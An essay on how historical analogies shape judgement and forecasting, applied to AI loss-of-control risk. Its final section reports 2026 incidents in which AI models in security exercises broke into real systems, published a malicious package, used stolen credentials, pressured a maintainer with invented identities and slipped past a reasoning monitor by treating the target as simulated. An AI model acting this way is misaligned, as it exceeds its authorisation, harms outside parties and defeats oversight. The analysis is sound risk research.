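After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, President George Bush compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents of a war warned of another Vietnam. *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) calls it only a slight exaggeration to say that the United States "went to war over an analogy". Its experiments addressed the narrower question of how people fill the other roles in an analogy once they have accepted the first one.

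On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, researchers asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and then name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Bush. Bush was the hardest to match because he was the American president, like Franklin Roosevelt, but had led the early opposition to the aggressor, like Winston Churchill.

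Of the 42 students whose answers Spellman and Holyoak could use, 21 matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with its earlier self. Another 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight separated the leader from his country. The choice also affected how students matched Saudi Arabia. Of those who matched the United States with itself and found a match for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain. None of the students who had matched the United States with Britain also matched Saudi Arabia with Britain.

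People apparently want the people and countries in an analogy to fit together, so an early choice can settle several later ones. In a second experiment, Spellman and Holyoak found that they could influence that choice using only accurate information. They gave 76 other students one of four short histories of the war. One emphasised Churchill's leadership and how late the United States had joined, and another emphasised Roosevelt and American supplies. Among students who kept leader and country together, 11 of the 13 who had read the first history chose Churchill, and 11 of the 12 who had read the second chose Roosevelt. The other two histories were meant to pair Churchill with the United States or Roosevelt with Britain, but most students still kept each leader with his own country.

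Someone speaking about the East India Company could likewise influence whether listeners see humanity as the British state or as Bengal, just by emphasizing Parliament's reforms or the Battle of Plassey.

Spellman and Holyoak had to leave out 80 of the 122 students in the first experiment, many of whom could not name a counterpart for Bush. Their results therefore describe people who knew the Second World War fairly well. Few people know that much about the Mamluks, so a speaker who brings them up probably has even more influence over how listeners match present-day actors to historical ones.

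Spellman and Holyoak review earlier laboratory work suggesting that people are better at comparing two events than at choosing which event to compare. The past event that comes to mind depends heavily on surface resemblance. Once people have both events in front of them, they pay more attention to causes. If so, people make many of their mistakes when choosing the event, before they start comparing.

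### Korea in the Vietnam debates

Unlike students advising an imaginary president, the officials studied in Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) had something at stake. They were the officials around President Lyndon Johnson who decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send American troops to the South. Khong used records of their private discussions as well as their speeches. The officials talked about Munich and about Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, but Johnson and several of his advisers thought most about Korea.

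Khong argues that an analogy can help officials with six tasks: defining the situation, judging the stakes, finding a possible response, estimating its chances of success, deciding whether it is morally right, and identifying its dangers. In 1950 communist North Korea invaded South Korea, and the United States intervened and saved the South. An official who saw Vietnam as another Korea would conclude that one state was attacking another, that much more than one small country was at stake, and that American troops could succeed. He would also see a danger that China would send in its army, as it had in Korea when American forces approached its border.

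The fear of China is Khong's best evidence that the Korean analogy shaped the decision. If officials had cited Korea only to sell a war they already wanted, they could have chosen the much heavier bombing campaign that the military chiefs favoured. Johnson instead escalated gradually, and the analogy helps to explain both why he intervened and why he held back.

But Johnson didn't need an analogy to worry about China, which bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964. The historian Fredrik Logevall argues in *Choosing War* (1999) that Johnson and his advisers were privately pessimistic about winning and escalated largely to protect their own and their country's credibility. Archival evidence can make it plausible that analogies influenced a real decision, but historians can't measure that influence because they can't rerun 1965 with officials who had never heard of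 Korea. Experiments allow researchers to measure it, though mostly in people who don't make such decisions. Blair and colleagues cite evidence that officials usually respond to experiments much as the public does, although they did not test any officials.

Khong's study also describes officials arguing over two analogies for the Vietnam War. In October 1964 George Ball, the under-secretary of state, wrote a long memorandum explaining why South Vietnam was not Korea. The United States had fought in Korea under a UN mandate and alongside a stable government whose people were willing to fight. The war there had begun with an army crossing a border, while much of the fighting in South Vietnam was an insurgency. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam was a better guide. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered with a memorandum arguing that the United States was not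 in France's position, because France had been a colonial power fighting an unpopular war while divided at home.

Each man was good at finding differences in the other's precedent. Ball's forecast proved much more accurate, but his careful list of differences did not change the policy. Personal experience probably influenced which precedent the men and their colleagues trusted. Ball had been a lawyer for the French government in the last years of its rule in Indochina, and Dean Rusk had been responsible for East Asia at the State Department during the Korean War. In discussions of AI, engineers may similarly think first of earlier software, and diplomats of arms treaties.

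### Neustadt and May's lists

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught a course at Harvard on how officials could use history better, and published its methods in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They assumed that officials would reason from the past regardless of advice, so they tried to slow the process down. They advised officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation before listing how it resembles and differs from a past case. The order matters because someone who begins with Munich may fill gaps in their knowledge of the present with facts from 1938.

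One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of an influenza virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. Officials knew that the virus had infected other soldiers at the base but not whether it would spread further, and many presumed that if it did, it might be as deadly as the 1918 virus. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December because of reports that some recipients had developed a paralysing illness. By then, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine.

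Early in the planning, Russell Alexander, a public health adviser, asked what new evidence would make his colleagues change course. They did not pursue the question, but Neustadt and May made it part of their method. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) recommends almost the same question to people who compare concessions to Russia over Ukraine with the concessions to Hitler. It points out that anyone who relies on the comparison assumes the differences are unimportant, including Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons. That assumption may be defensible, but it is much harder to defend than the bare statement that this is another Munich.

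The method can be applied to AI. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let its newest model approve changes to the code that trains its successor. People now review every change, but under the plan they would review only one in a hundred. Someone objects that the Mamluks stayed in power for centuries partly because they controlled the training of new Mamluks.

| List | What the company might write |
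|---|---|
| Known | The model finds more errors than human reviewers do, and it can often tell when someone is testing it |
| Unclear | Whether it would approve a harmful change if it expected nobody to check |
| Presumed | The company could return to full human review within a week |
| Likenesses to the Mamluks | The servant helps to form its own successors, and the employer gradually loses the ability to do the work |
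| Differences from the Mamluks | Every change leaves a record, and a different model can check it |

The lists don't settle whether the company should go ahead, but they identify a presumption it can test. Before it moves its reviewers to other jobs, it could hand all the work back to them for a week and see whether they can still do it. Managers could also answer Alexander's question in advance, for example by agreeing to restore full review if the model approves even one serious flaw planted by testers. Since the model may recognise planted flaws, catching them all would be weaker evidence than missing one.

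Neustadt and May supported their advice with case histories and their experience of teaching it, not with a trial comparing officials who used the lists with officials who didn't. Ball had done much of what they recommend, but he still lost the argument. The method probably works best before anyone in the discussion has become attached to a precedent.

They also advised officials to consider more than one past case, and language models might help find these cases. In *Past Meets Present*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked models to suggest historical events that resembled a given event. The models sometimes invented events or fell back on stock comparisons. Li and colleagues had the models propose several candidates, checked on Wikipedia that the events had happened, and then had the models reject weak matches and try again. This improved the models' scores somewhat, but the scores measured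 how closely two events resembled each other, not whether the comparison helped anyone make a better decision. Someone looking for precedents about AI risk also has reason not to rely only on an AI system to find them.

### Forecasts from analogies and base rates

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), the researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether analogies can improve predictions. They gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a company takeover and a quarrel between countries over river water. For each conflict, the experts chose from a short list of possible outcomes.

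In the structured method, an expert lists as many similar past conflicts as possible, rates how similar each one is, and says which of the listed outcomes best matches how it ended. Someone else then works out the forecast by a fixed rule. Suppose an expert on the nurses' dispute remembers three strikes and rates their similarity 8, 5 and 3 out of 10, and the one she rated 8 ended in a compromise. If the rule is to follow the most similar case, the forecast is a compromise, even if she feels that the nurses will win.

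| How the forecast was made | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing an outcome at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies from experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts who relied on their own judgement did little better than chance. The improvement to 46 percent is encouraging, though it is based on only eight conflicts. The 60 percent figure calls for more caution, because experts who can recall several relevant cases, including one they took part in, may be better forecasters whatever method they use. Role-playing also helps. In an earlier study, Green had students act out the same kinds of conflict, and about 62 percent of their forecasts were correct.

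The conflicts Green and Armstrong studied suited a test because strikes and corporate takeovers are common and the researchers knew how each dispute had ended. An expert on strikes can remember several and has seen which resemblances mattered. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and no one can yet check a forecast of loss of control against an outcome. The structured method could still get people to list more cases and say how similar they think each one is, but there is no evidence that it would make their forecasts about AI as accurate as their forecasts about strikes.

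The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a much larger number of predictions for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts barely beat chance and did worse than simple statistical rules. Those who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially on long-range forecasts in their own field.

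Tetlock and his colleagues later ran a team in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They found that about an hour of training made people's forecasts roughly 10 percent more accurate. The training taught people, among other things, to start with a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. For example, to estimate the chance that a particular country will have a successful coup next year, a forecaster could start with the figure of about 2 percent from Powell and Thyne's data and raise it if the country had a coup recently. Starting from a vivid memory of Chile in 1973 would probably make the initial estimate much too high.

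Most questions in the tournament had answers within a year, and Tetlock's earlier experts had done little better than chance when forecasting five years ahead. A forecast about losing control of AI may cover decades and concerns something that has never happened. It has no base rate of its own, so people have to borrow one from other events, and they disagree about which events to use.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held a forecasting tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions. The typical AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap.

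Some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off despite their better records on subjects such as elections and wars, so skill at forecasting those subjects evidently doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI. This doesn't show that the superforecasters' estimate for extinction is too low, since a system can excel at mathematics without being dangerous.

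### Comparing AI to other things

The analogies people hear for AI may affect which laws they want, even though most of them will never make a formal forecast. A survey of 55 analogies by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists what each one emphasises to policymakers. Calling AI the new electricity draws attention to its many uses and who benefits from them, while calling it a weapon of mass destruction draws attention to who else might get it. Maas thinks an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair when people use an analogy to describe AI, but a prediction based on one can be wrong.

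Maas's clearest examples of the influence of analogies come from internet policy. For over a decade the US military treated "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. He writes that this expanded its role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In the mid-2000s American courts compared search engines to newspaper editors, who have broad freedom to choose what they print. People who call data "the new oil" tend to treat it as the property of whoever extracts it, while people who call it labour want to pay those who produce it.

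It is harder to show that the comparison caused the policy, because generals who wanted a larger role in computer security had good reason to prefer a word that made it sound like territory. Khong at least had records of what officials told one another in private, but Maas's short case histories are less detailed.

An experiment that Maas cites avoids this problem. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a description of a city's crime that called the crime either a beast or a virus. People who read "beast" were more likely than those who read "virus" to recommend tougher policing over social reforms, but a majority of both groups preferred policing. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect again the next year with revised answer options. A single word probably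 has little effect, if any, on people's views on crime.

The AI disputes in Maas's survey were mostly unsettled when he wrote it. Lawyers had compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals, each of which has a different status under the laws of war. A chatbot's maker might escape liability for some of what it writes if the chatbot resembles a search engine more than an author. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the artists' work. Defenders replied that the systems were more like an inspector who measures every picture.

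Two American judges have since disagreed about a similar comparison. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use under copyright law, but that keeping pirated copies was not. He compared the authors' fear of competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected the comparison because no child could produce an endless supply of competing books. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it had not offered good evidence that its models would harm their sales. The comparison therefore did not decide who won, but under Chhabria's reasoning later authors might succeed if they had better evidence of lost sales.

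Allison Chen, Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed 470 people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions (*Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, 2025). People who saw the companion video were more willing to say that the models had a range of mental capacities. A few minutes of description changed their beliefs, at least briefly, without teaching them anything new about what the models could do.

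In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng, Angela Lee and colleagues instead collected people's own metaphors for AI from about 12,000 responses over a year. These metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. But someone who already distrusts AI companies may call AI a thief for that reason, so the study can't show whether the metaphor or the distrust came first.

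Neither of these studies used a historical precedent or asked people to choose between policies. Blair and colleagues' design would suit such a study well. Researchers could describe the same AI law to several groups and change only the sponsor's stated reason, citing nuclear weapons to one group, the East India Company to another and expert advice to a third. If all three reasons persuaded people equally well, the precedents would add nothing that expert advice could not.

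## When an argument from precedent holds

A survey experiment could show that citing the East India Company increases support for an AI law, but it would not show whether the Company is a good analogy for AI. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when an analogy supports its conclusion, mostly by studying scientists who argued from analogies and later learned whether they were right.

### Hesse's and Bartha's tests

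Counting similarities fails as a test of an argument from precedent, though it is the obvious method. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90 percent chance that they will agree in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, explains that nobody knows how to count properties, and that people choose to mention similarities or differences depending on whether they like the comparison.

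Some similarities even weaken the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are a better argument for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer and less like Antarctica. Similarly, the East India Company needed its government's courts and loans, and the more an AI company shares that dependence, the less reason there is to expect it to escape its government's control.

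In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse proposed stricter tests. In the source case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. By Hesse's standard, they had to drop the comparison when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

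Bartha's own version, from *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), loosens both conditions. The source case needs a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one, but the connection doesn't have to be causal. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they did electricity. He was right, though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. Bartha also thinks the argument determines which differences matter. A box differs from a rectangle in many ways, but the proof that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter is still a good reason to suspect that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area.

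In historical precedents, the connection between the shared features and the outcome is nearly always causal. The shared features must therefore have helped cause the outcome, and no known difference may prevent them from doing so in the new case.

Suppose the owner of a hardware shop discovers that her bookkeeper has been overpaying himself for years, but she can't dismiss him because nobody else understands the accounts. A hospital manager hears the story and thinks of the AI system that now draws up the hospital's staff rosters. The shop and the hospital both handed over an essential job, let the other people who could do it leave, and cannot follow the work in detail. The manager infers that the hospital might not be able to remove the system even if it started doing harm.

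The manager first has to find out why the owner is stuck. If it is because only the bookkeeper understands the accounts, the shared features explain the outcome. If it is because the bookkeeper is her brother and she dreads the family quarrel, they don't explain it, and the manager can't learn anything about rosters from her story. He then has to look for differences that would keep the hospital from getting stuck in the same way. The AI system's ability to work all night is irrelevant, but it would matter if the hospital still employed three people who draw up the rosters by hand one week in every month, because it could then manage without the system.

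Bartha claims only that an argument that passes his tests is worth investigating. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and experiments on animals and then people showed that it did. The curled tails were a good reason to run those experiments, but not to start prescribing the drug. Similarly, a precedent for AI risk that passes Bartha's tests is a reason to investigate the danger. It shows that the danger is more than conceivable, but falls well short of showing that it is likely.

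Other philosophers doubt that anyone can do better than judge each case on its facts. John Norton argues that no general rule makes analogies work. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he inferred that they were mountaintops. The fact that sunlight catches high ground first, on the moon as on Earth, justified his inference. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* criticizes Bartha's criteria for still depending on ambiguous words such as "essential" and "critical".

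That complaint has some force when the source case is historical, because historians often disagree about causes. Cortés's conquest gives little reason to worry about AI if smallpox destroyed the Aztec empire, but more if his alliances did. Bartha's tests can't settle that dispute, but they show that it matters more than the number of features Cortés shares with an AI system.

### Miller's catalogue

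The economist James Miller posted *Precedents for the Unprecedented* online in December 2025 to show that worries about superintelligence "track recurring failure modes in our world". *Precedents* describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and gives precedents for each, about a hundred in all, usually followed by a sentence or two on the AI counterpart. Many of the precedents come from biology or engineering rather than political history.

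| Danger | One of Miller's precedents |
|---|---|
| A more capable party takes over | The Norman conquest of England |
| Systems with very different goals all seek power | Revolutionaries who seize the army and the newspapers first |
| Hired power turns on its employer | Carthage's unpaid mercenaries |
| A system maximises a poor measure of what people want | Soviet factories that met quotas in tons by making a few huge nails |
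| Events move too fast for people to intervene | Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes of faulty automated trading |
| A system rewrites people's values | Fungi that steer the ants they infect |
| Competition punishes caution | Doping in sport |
| A profitable system runs on suffering | Rubber extraction in the Congo Free State |
| Bystanders bear the risk | Leaded petrol |
| Leaders knowingly gamble on disaster | Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor |
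| Oversight rewards deception | Volkswagen cars that recognised emissions tests |
| People can't afford to switch a system off | Banks that governments dare not let fail |
| A creation drifts from its founders' goals | The Franciscans, who began in poverty and acquired property |

Miller calls the essay an experiment in writing with extensive AI help and says he could not have written it otherwise. He thinks it is significant that a current system can help argue that its successors may be catastrophic. This is a significant sign of what AI can do, but it adds little to the argument, because the same system would presumably help someone else write a hundred reassuring precedents.

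The entries vary a lot in quality, and Volkswagen's is one of the best. Its engineers wrote software that detected an official emissions test and ran the engine cleanly only during the test. Regulators rewarded cars for passing, just as developers reward AI systems for good results, and AI systems can often recognise tests too. An important difference is that the engineers intended to cheat, whereas an AI system would have to learn to cheat in training without anybody intending it. Researchers can check by experiment whether that happens, so the Volkswagen case meets Bartha's standard for a good analogy.

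The Maginot Line is a much weaker precedent. France fortified its border with Germany, and in 1940 the German army went through the Ardennes forest instead. Miller concludes that safety measures may only push an AI system into hiding its dangerous behaviour. But the fortifications did not make Germany hostile. The case shows how a determined enemy deals with an obstacle, while the disagreement about AI is mostly over whether training will produce an enemy at all.

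### What a search for disasters can show

Like his ten cases of hired power, Miller's whole catalogue shows that such failures happen but not how often, because he found them by looking for failures. Help from AI strengthens this selection effect, since the easier it is to find examples, the weaker they are as evidence that the failures are common. With all of history and biology to choose from, he could have filled his chapters even if powerful servants hardly ever betray their masters.

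Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little such a list should change anyone's mind. Suppose that betrayal is either common, with half of all powerful servants overthrowing their employers, or rare, with one in ten doing so. A reader starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that it is common. Suppose also that someone who went looking for betrayals would be 99 percent likely to come back with a long list if they were common, and 95 percent likely if they were rare. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the last two should be small, because history is long. After seeing the list, the reader should believe that betrayal is common with probability

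(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.099 ÷ 0.954 ≈ 0.104.

The reader's belief rises from 10 percent to about 10.4 percent. A list twice as long would hardly raise it further if the searcher could have found one in either case. A reassuring list, such as one of loyal servants, is equally weak evidence. It might reverse the two likelihoods, but the reader's belief would then fall only to about 9.6 percent.

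Now suppose someone draws twenty powerful servants at random from a complete register, without knowing how any of them behaved, and finds that four overthrew their employers. If the true rate is one in ten, the chance of getting exactly four is about 9 percent. If it is one in two, the chance is less than half of one percent. The sample therefore favours the lower rate by about 19 to 1, and the reader's probability that betrayal is common should fall from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. Ten takeovers in the sample would have favoured the higher rate by about 27,000 to 1. We can therefore learn far more from twenty cases drawn at random than from a hundred that someone went looking for.

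A rate of one in ten would still be frightening if the loss were permanent. The purpose of sampling is to find the rate, whether or not it is comforting.

No complete register of powerful servants exists, but researchers have made similar lists for other things. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, read short descriptions from a dataset meant to cover every threat or use of force by one state against another between 1993 and 2014. He had previously read mostly about disputes that grew into something larger, and reading these descriptions made him realize how rarely a crisis becomes a war. He notes that a university course on war might well assign a long study of how the First World War began, but would be very unlikely to assign brief accounts of how twenty randomly chosen wars began.

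A researcher could improve Miller's chapter on hired power by taking every mercenary contract that one Italian city signed in a century and recording how each ended. This would take years in an archive and be less dramatic than the fall of Carthage's treasury to its own troops, but it would give the first decent estimate of how often mercenaries turned on their employers, at least in that city.

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

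Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Kokotajlo about disease and the conquistadors, wrote in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies to argue about AI risk. He collected ten from well-known commentators, including comparisons of AI to an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and a summoned spirit. He accepted that some explain an idea well, but thought they also leave people with a detailed picture of how AI will behave and no reason to believe it.

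Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when people also raise golden retrievers. The chimpanzee example shows that an animal raised with care can still be dangerous. To show that AI is likely to be dangerous, Cotra would need a reason to think AI is more like the chimpanzee than the dog.

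Barnett took this as a reason to drop such comparisons, but Bartha's tests suggest asking why the two animals differ. Retrievers are safe mostly because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and kept the ones they could live with. A chimpanzee raised carefully in someone's house has no such ancestry. AI training resembles breeding in one important way, since developers reinforce behaviour they like and discourage behaviour they don't. The comparison therefore depends on how well that sort of selection works.

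One of Miller's better analogies comes from fox breeding. Silver foxes bred for tameness became tame, but they also developed softer ears, differently shaped skulls and new coat patterns. Miller suggests that training an AI system to be helpful may similarly make it flatter people or hide its doubts. Unlike the foxes, an AI system may well know that it is being trained.

Barnett also objected to a common argument from evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced humans who use contraception and care about many things besides their genes. People infer that training may likewise produce AI systems with goals their developers never chose. Barnett asked why they don't compare training to how a person learns during a lifetime, which often instils the values their parents hoped for.

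Garfinkel has a different objection to the evolution argument, which he admits feels a little sophistic. Suppose evolution had produced people who cared only about spreading their genes. That would suggest that training produces AI systems that care only about preserving themselves, which would be even more alarming. If that observation would have been worse news, the fact that humans care about other things can't be bad news on its own. Garfinkel also finds some comfort in the human case, because evolution selected against random violence and most people today find it very hard to kill, although the aversion seems to weaken with methods our ancestors never knew, such as drone strikes. He gives the human record a B-minus as evidence about training AI systems not to kill.

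Barnett wanted detailed arguments about AI systems themselves instead of analogies. He expected developers to train AI systems on human writing, test them constantly, and shape them to be useful and friendly. He also expected the systems to join society gradually, under growing regulation. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends but said it was not an argument.

One reader replied that nobody had a working theory of AI systems to extrapolate from, and that calling the forecast "straightforward" hid the intuitions behind it. The reader described the result as "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". This objection is largely correct, because anyone who extends a trend uses today's systems as the source case and future ones as the target, and has to assume that whatever produced the trend will continue. But Barnett's source case is much better than a chimpanzee, because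 it is the same kind of thing as the target and researchers can experiment on it. His method is probably the best available for AI systems a year or two away. It is much less reliable for superintelligence, which would differ most from today's systems in the capabilities that people worry about.

### When "AI is different" is a reason

The base rate for losing control of AI depends on the reference class, and the available classes give different rates. Superintelligence could belong with new technologies, most of which people have learned to manage. It could belong with encounters between strong and weak societies, which often ended badly for the weak. Or it could belong with populations that rulers held down by force, sometimes for centuries. We can't determine the right class from history, because it depends on features of systems that nobody has built.

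Some sceptics complain that people who fear AI find a reason to exclude it from every reassuring reference class. If a sceptic says that slaveholders controlled millions of people, the answer is that superintelligence would be far more capable than any slave. If the sceptic says that progress depends on a limited supply of chips, the answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the shortage. The sceptics call this reasoning self-sealing because it lets people dismiss facts about the past on the grounds that AI is different, and facts about present systems on the grounds that those aren't the dangerous kind. They think this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk anywhere from 1 to 50 percent.

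Garfinkel has a milder explanation for that spread. When a risk is hard to analyse, evidence and argument can't move people far, so they mostly end up near where they began. Some worried people seem to begin near 50 percent and ask for evidence that AI is safe, while Garfinkel begins much lower and needs evidence that it is dangerous. Analogies may mainly affect these starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a comparison built from familiar facts gives people no new evidence, so some philosophers think its proper use is to show that a hypothesis deserves a serious starting probability. If so, two people who begin from different precedents can both reason well afterwards and still disagree.

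Things without precedent do happen, though the sceptics are right about some versions of the argument. Someone who estimated the power of the first atomic bomb from earlier bombs would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. The physicists who expected something different had good reason to, because they could explain how a chain reaction releases energy and had built a reactor that sustained one.

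"AI is different" is a reason to reject a precedent when the people who say it can name the difference, explain which causal link it breaks, and say what they would expect to observe if they were wrong. The claim that software can copy itself while an army has to recruit meets this standard, since researchers can test whether a model is able to install itself on another machine. The claim that a superintelligence would be clever enough to find a way doesn't meet it, because people could use it to answer any objection.

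Reassuring differences have to meet the same standard. The most important is that no ruler could train subjects or inspect their minds as developers can with AI. Developers choose what a system learns from and which behaviour to reward. They can put it through millions of situations, then restore it to an earlier state so that it remembers none of them. They can also examine its internal workings, though they understand them only partly. A sultan who bought a boy for his guard had a decade or so to make him loyal, and couldn't start again with the same boy if he failed.

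Rulers lost power to their guards in palace coups partly because they couldn't know what the soldiers would do once circumstances changed. If developers could know this about AI systems, the coups would be much weaker warnings about AI. So the argument from precedent depends on how well training and inspection work, which researchers can study.

Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery. The sceptics cite this as a reason to put little trust in armchair predictions about a technology with no precedent, but it also undermines their own reassuring comparison of AI to coerced labour. Nobody can confidently apply that history to AI without knowing why coercion worked for so long and why it stopped.

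### AI systems that broke into real computers

By late 2026 people no longer needed the analogy with mercenaries to show that an AI system might do serious unauthorised harm. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

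Claude Mythos 5's behavior was the most worrying. It tried to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, but needed an email address to register. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

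Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had more or less accepted this explanation in July, but its researchers later tested it by rerunning the model from various points in the record with different evidence. Stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies given the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and said it had relied too heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

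The other models behaved differently. An internal research model decided it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, although it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

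Anthropic's figures also show how much depends on the reference class, even with direct evidence. Its researchers searched about 481 million records and found only these four incidents, across seven runs. That makes the behaviour look extremely rare, but only about 9 million of the records showed any sign of internet access. In the researchers' simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far their better behaviour would carry over to real systems. The search shows how often such break-ins had happened, while the simulation is a better guide to what a model will do when it gets the chance. Neither estimates how often AI systems would try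 to take control from people.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July, during a test with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action by AI agents against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the incident involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why one of the models, Mythos 5, pursued such an attack without authorisation.

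Anthropic's four incidents fit the precedent of the Soviet nail factory better than that of the Mamluks, who wanted the throne. Anthropic found no sign that a model had goals beyond its task, worked with other systems or tried to hide what it had done. Someone who expects AI to behave like an ambitious general will look for plots and secret loyalties, and could miss a system that does great damage while trying to finish the job it was given.

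The incidents also give early evidence about training and inspection. No sultan could replay the spring of 1250 with different evidence in front of his guards, but Anthropic's researchers could do almost exactly that with their models, and their newer models behave better in simulations. However, pre-release tests had not revealed the problem with Mythos 5. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack. Developers therefore have an advantage that rulers lacked, but so far it is unreliable.

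Much of the argument about AI risk still depends on analogy. In Anthropic's four incidents, people had told the models to attack something and had turned off the safeguards used in Anthropic's released products. None of the models controlled anything that society depended on. We can therefore learn very little from these incidents about whether more capable systems would work together, whether they would try to keep power once they had it, or how a government would respond if switching them off meant shutting down its hospitals.

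Even the step from these models to future ones is an argument by analogy. Physicists also argue by analogy when they study "dumb holes", laboratory systems that trap sound much as a black hole traps light, to learn about black holes they can't visit. Critics object that nobody knows whether the equations behind the comparison describe real black holes. Pharmacologists who test drugs on mice have stronger grounds for their analogy, because they know a good deal about the biology that mice and people share.

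AI researchers have some grounds for arguing from today's systems to future ones, because developers will probably build future systems with related methods. But today's systems give little evidence of how they would behave if a takeover could succeed, just as the East India Company gave little evidence of its later conduct while the Mughals were strong.
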